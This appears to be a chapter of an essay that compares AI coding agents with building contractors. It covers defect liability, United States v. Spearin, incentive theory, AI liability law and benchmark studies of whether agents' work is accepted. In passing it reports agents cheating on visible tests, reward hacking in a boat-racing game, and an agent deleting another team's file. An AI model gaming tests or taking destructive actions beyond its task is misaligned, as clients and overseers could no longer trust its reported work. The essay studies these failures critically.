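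### Faults that appear later

A patent defect is one that a reasonable inspection at completion would reveal, such as a cracked window. A latent defect is one that the inspection would miss, such as the short wall ties in the Edinburgh schools. The difference affects how long the builder remains liable. California, for example, generally allows claims for four years after substantial completion if the defect was patent and ten if it was latent.

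Under an older American doctrine, an owner who accepted the work also accepted responsibility for its defects. Block reports that a New Jersey court rejected this doctrine for both architects and contractors in 1968. Two exceptions survived elsewhere. One protects a contractor who followed plans that weren't obviously dangerous, and the other applies when the owner discovered the danger or should have. A client who accepts a building without inspecting it may therefore lose some protection against patent defects.

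### The Brooklyn dry dock

Under the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which Block quotes, a builder whose house fell and killed its owner was put to death. The same person was responsible for the design and the workmanship, so there was little need to ask which was at fault. Once designers and builders became separate, courts had to decide which of them was responsible. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918) is still the leading American case.

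Spearin, a contractor, agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A six-foot brick sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans specified the location, size and material of a replacement section. Spearin followed the plans, and the government accepted the new section. About a year later, heavy rain during a high tide burst the sewer in several places and flooded the excavation.

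The cause was a dam more than five feet high in a larger sewer nearby. It diverted most of the water into the six-foot sewer. None of the plans showed the dam, and the officials in charge didn't know it was there. They did know the sewers had overflowed in earlier years, but nobody had told Spearin.

Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to continue unless the government took responsibility for the damage and for the risk of another flood. After 15 months of investigation and letters, the Secretary of the Navy cancelled the contract. The Court upheld an award to Spearin of $141,180.86, about 36 times the estimated cost of the repair. The award covered about $81,000 in unpaid expenses and $60,000 in lost profit.

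A contractor who promises a result for a fixed price normally bears the cost of unforeseen difficulties, such as ground that sinks. But the Court held that a contractor who must follow the owner's plans isn't responsible for defects in them. The government had prescribed how to build the sewer, and so had implicitly guaranteed that a sewer built that way would be adequate. The contract required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans, but these general clauses didn't shift the risk to him. His duty to check the plans meant reporting discrepancies, not judging whether the design would work.

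The Court said that Spearin might have borne the risk if the contract hadn't included rebuilding the sewer. Go Syfert's *United States v. Spearin*, a list of later cases that cite the ruling, includes a 2025 federal appeals court decision that restated the rule. Lawyers still argue over whether the rule covers an outline design that the contractor has to complete. English law is less generous to contractors. In 1876 the House of Lords held that the City of London had not implicitly guaranteed its plans for rebuilding Blackfriars Bridge, even though part of the specified method had proved useless.

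### Who answers for what

A performance clause puts more of the risk on the contractor. If the government had asked for a sewer that could carry the yard's storm water at high tide, and had left the size and route to Spearin, he would probably have had to pay when it burst.

The clause has to be definite, though. The American law firm Stimmel Law describes a contract for a jet hangar that required fire protection "in accordance with" a national bulletin. The designers insisted this meant elaborate galvanized steel barriers in the roof. But the bulletin gave only general criteria, and its requirement for noncombustible material would have allowed heavy aluminium foil. The owner ended up paying the contractor more than $100,000 extra.

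In American practice, responsibility usually falls as follows, though a contract can change any of it:

| Cause of the fault | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Something the owner's documents prescribed | The owner, who may have a claim against the architect |
| Work that departs from the documents | The contractor |
| A result that falls short of a performance clause | The contractor |
| A design change that the contractor suggested | Often the contractor |
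| An unforeseen difficulty under a fixed price | The contractor |

In the first row's case, the owner guarantees the plans to the contractor, but the architect owes the owner only the care and skill that architects ordinarily use. If a careful architect's design fails anyway, the owner may have to pay the contractor and be unable to recover the money from anyone else.

Some owners avoid this by hiring one firm to design and build. Block argues that courts hold an architect who also acts as contractor to a higher standard than an architect or a contractor alone would face. An AI agent that writes a program resembles a design-build firm because it also makes many of the design decisions, but unlike a firm, it cannot pay for its mistakes.

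### Paying for what can be measured

Payment affects how builders work, as well as who bears a loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and very disruptive. Commercial building contracts often do.

In their model, a contractor divides effort between careful work, *t*₁, which the homeowner can't measure, and punctuality, *t*₂, which the homeowner can. The pay is

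α*x* + β

where *x* is the measured punctuality, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for the fixed sum and doesn't mind how it is divided. Without careful work, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner.

Suppose the contractor will work 40 hours even without a bonus, and the value of the job is *t*₁ × *t*₂, where *t*₁ is the hours spent on careful work and *t*₂ the hours spent on speed. With no bonus (α = 0), the contractor has no reason to refuse the homeowner's request to spend 20 hours on each, which gives a value of 400. With any bonus for punctuality, an hour of careful work earns nothing extra, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. The value falls to 0 × 40 = 0, and working more hours on speed doesn't raise it, so the best contract has no bonus.

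Real contractors also want recommendations and take pride in their work, so a small bonus would seldom be this harmful. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another possible explanation, that homeowners change the design so often that a deadline would lose its force. Still, their theory explains why being able to specify and inspect the quality lets commercial clients reward speed more safely.

Under the model, each task should also go to only one person, and tasks that are easy to measure should go to different people than tasks that are hard to measure. A worker who is responsible only for quality can't neglect it to earn a bonus for speed.

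A manager can create the same problem for an agent by making matching bills the only condition for acceptance. That condition doesn't reward code that the staff can maintain, just as the contractor wasn't rewarded for careful work. Vaid's agents cheated much more often after reading that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance.

### A builder with nothing to lose

The largest difference between an agent and a building contractor is that the agent owns nothing, can't be sued, and has no livelihood to protect. A client can't use retention to get it to come back, a surety couldn't recover a loss from it, and losing its next job wouldn't harm it.

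But retention also gives the client a fund for repairs, which a client can set aside whoever does the work. A bond involves a third party that has examined the builder's record, and an insurer could examine an agent's record too. A reputation informs the next client even if the builder doesn't worry about it, and published cheating rates for agents are already useful in this way. These arrangements can help the client choose an agent and pay for its mistakes, but they don't give the agent a reason to be careful.

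*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions for an AI with contracts between people. A complete contract would state what someone gets for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, partly because people can't think of every situation and partly because a court can't verify everything that matters. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

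People who train AI face the same difficulty with reward functions, the formulas that score an AI's behaviour during training. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game. The program learned to score highly by circling around targets without finishing the race.

In another example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later somebody puts a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on moving boxes, it will knock the vase over. A person hired to move the boxes would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the contract's implied terms. The worker knows that a broken vase could mean paying for the damage, losing the job, or feeling ashamed.

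They don't think giving the AI a list of norms can solve this, because the right action varies too much. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, the vase may not matter, unless it is sacred to the patients. They propose building AI that can consult the surrounding rules and customs, as people do.

The 2018 paper mainly discussed systems that learned from rewards. A current language model has been trained on plenty of text about vases and would probably go around one. But a human worker knows the implied term and expects a penalty for breaking it, while an agent may know the term and face no penalty. The agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file even though it had surely learned that colleagues don't do this.

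One reply is that training rewards are a kind of payment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result directly to these rewards. If a self-driving car gets strong rewards for speed and weak, unreliable ones for cooperating with other drivers, its designers may need to reduce the rewards for speed.

The resemblance is useful to developers but gives a client little control over a particular job. The developer rewards the model during training, before the client's work begins, so the billing manager can't withhold the reward if the work is bad. In this respect, training is more like an apprenticeship than a wage. A developer can use complaints about one model to train the next, and has a commercial reason to do so, but that doesn't repair the billing program.

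### Who can be made to pay

Both the developer that makes the model and the company that uses it can own money and be sued. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal's reasoning would apply even more strongly to a water company that sends out bills.

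California has gone further. Under a law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It mainly covers injuries to people and damage to their property or data, so it wouldn't help a business recover the cost of correcting its bills.

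The contract usually matters most in dividing responsibility between a business and its AI provider. In their standard terms, providers commonly promise little about accuracy and limit their liability to about what the customer paid over the past year. If the water company paid £6,000 in that year and a fault cost it £160,000, such a limit would leave it with at least £154,000 of the loss.

A client that wants more protection can hire a software firm that uses agents and takes responsibility for the result. Spencer (2024) argues in *The Contract, the Contractor, and the Capitalization of American Building* that general contractors won over investors with a similar promise, which neither architects nor craftsmen could make. Like a contractor, a software firm can agree to retention and provide a bond, and it has a reputation to protect. It will charge for the risk, so the client gives up some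 of the savings from using an agent.

### Whether people accept the finished work

Anyone who takes on this risk needs to know how often agents produce work that a careful client would accept. METR examined this in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, which the project's maintainers merge if they want to keep it.

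Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that agents had written to fix problems in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these changes had already passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, but they did not know which changes were which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR adjusted the agents' results for this strictness, for example by counting an acceptance rate of 34% as 50%.

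Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. On average, the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

The agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually respond to comments and try again, as a contractor does with a list of defects. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The results therefore show how unreliably a passing test indicated finished work, but they are much weaker evidence of what current agents could achieve after feedback.

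Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests newer models against a similar standard. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks based on projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. Many of the requirements resemble implied terms. For example, if the instructions mention a fault in one part of a program and a related part has the same fault, a good solution fixes both.

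An attempt that breaks any essential requirement scores zero, and the others are scored for overall quality. At the launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Because no attempt can score more than 100%, Fable 5.2 must have met all the essential requirements in at least about 49% of its attempts. The share could be considerably higher, since an attempt can meet them all and still score below 100%.

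Accepted human work wasn't perfect either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted. While checking the tasks, one of Cognition's agents found a latent defect, a security weakness in code that a project had already accepted, and the company reported it to the maintainers.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct measure of whether a client would accept an agent's work. It tests agents on real freelance projects that professionals had completed for pay, and an agent succeeds if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

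That is a more than sixteenfold increase in 13 months, so a rule based on last year's failures would be badly out of date. But even in the best result, nearly three projects in five fell short, and choosing another leading model would have halved the success rate. These figures support giving agents whole projects, provided the client has time to judge the result and a plan for rejecting it.

### One cycle with both programs

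The water company's manager accepts the new program on Monday, but only for a trial. For one quarterly billing cycle, the old and new programs each calculate all 400,000 bills from the same readings. Customers receive the old program's bills after staff correct the known faults. The new program's bills go into a file, and the live accounts stay in the old system.

The two programs agree to the penny on 393,400 bills. Of the other 6,600, the manager expected 6,000 to differ:

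- 800 community halls are on the new tariff.
- 4,200 properties have more than one meter, and the old program adds too many standing charges.
- 1,000 low-income customers have a new meter, and the old program drops their discount.

The checking program also tests the size of each expected difference. For instance, a hall with a standing charge of £18 should have a new bill exactly £9 lower than the old one. Without this test, an unrelated mistake could go unnoticed among the expected differences.

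That leaves 600 unexplained differences. Before the trial began, the manager had made a list of the kinds of error that might appear and put one person's name beside each. These are their jobs:

| Kind of error | What the trial finds | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule is wrong or incomplete | 410 bills: no clause covers customers who move in and out within the same quarter | The billing manager, who wrote the rules |
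| The program breaks a clear rule | 170 bills: some credits are rounded the wrong way | The head of software, who accepted the code |
| The records are wrong | 20 bills: staff entered the wrong date for a new meter | The supervisor of meter records |
| Both programs make the same mistake | Nothing, because their bills agree | The head of complaints, whose staff will probably hear of it first |
| The code is too hard to maintain | Nothing, because the trial compares only bills | The programmer who will maintain it |

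The first two rows follow the reasoning in *Spearin*, which an English court might not follow. The manager shouldn't blame the agent for following an incomplete rule, and the head of software can't blame it for breaking a clear one. Each person needs enough time and authority to correct the error, but doesn't have to pay for it personally. The company remains responsible to its customers in all five cases.

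The fourth row could include the charge for moving day. If nobody decided on Friday which customer pays for that day, both programs still charge two customers for it, and comparing them does not reveal the mistake. The head of complaints therefore reviews common complaints during the trial instead of waiting for new ones. The programmer in the last row makes a small change, such as adding a tariff, to find out how hard the code is to change.

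Once the company has corrected the 600 differences and rerun the comparison, it can load the live accounts and start sending the new bills. But some rules didn't come up during the quarter, such as the annual price change and discounts that expire after a year. The company therefore treats the first year as a defects period. It keeps the old program working and saves every meter reading so staff can recalculate any bill.

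It also needs money for repairs. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a latent fault that affects 4,000 bills, and each costs £40 to correct. The expected cost is

0.10 × 4,000 × £40 = £16,000

If the fault occurs, the company will need £160,000. Setting aside £16,000 would cover only the average cost, so the finance director has to confirm that the company could find the other £144,000 or buy insurance for it.

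After the first annual price change, staff again check one bill from each of the 22 tariffs by hand. They also wait for the first yearly discounts to expire before switching off the old program.
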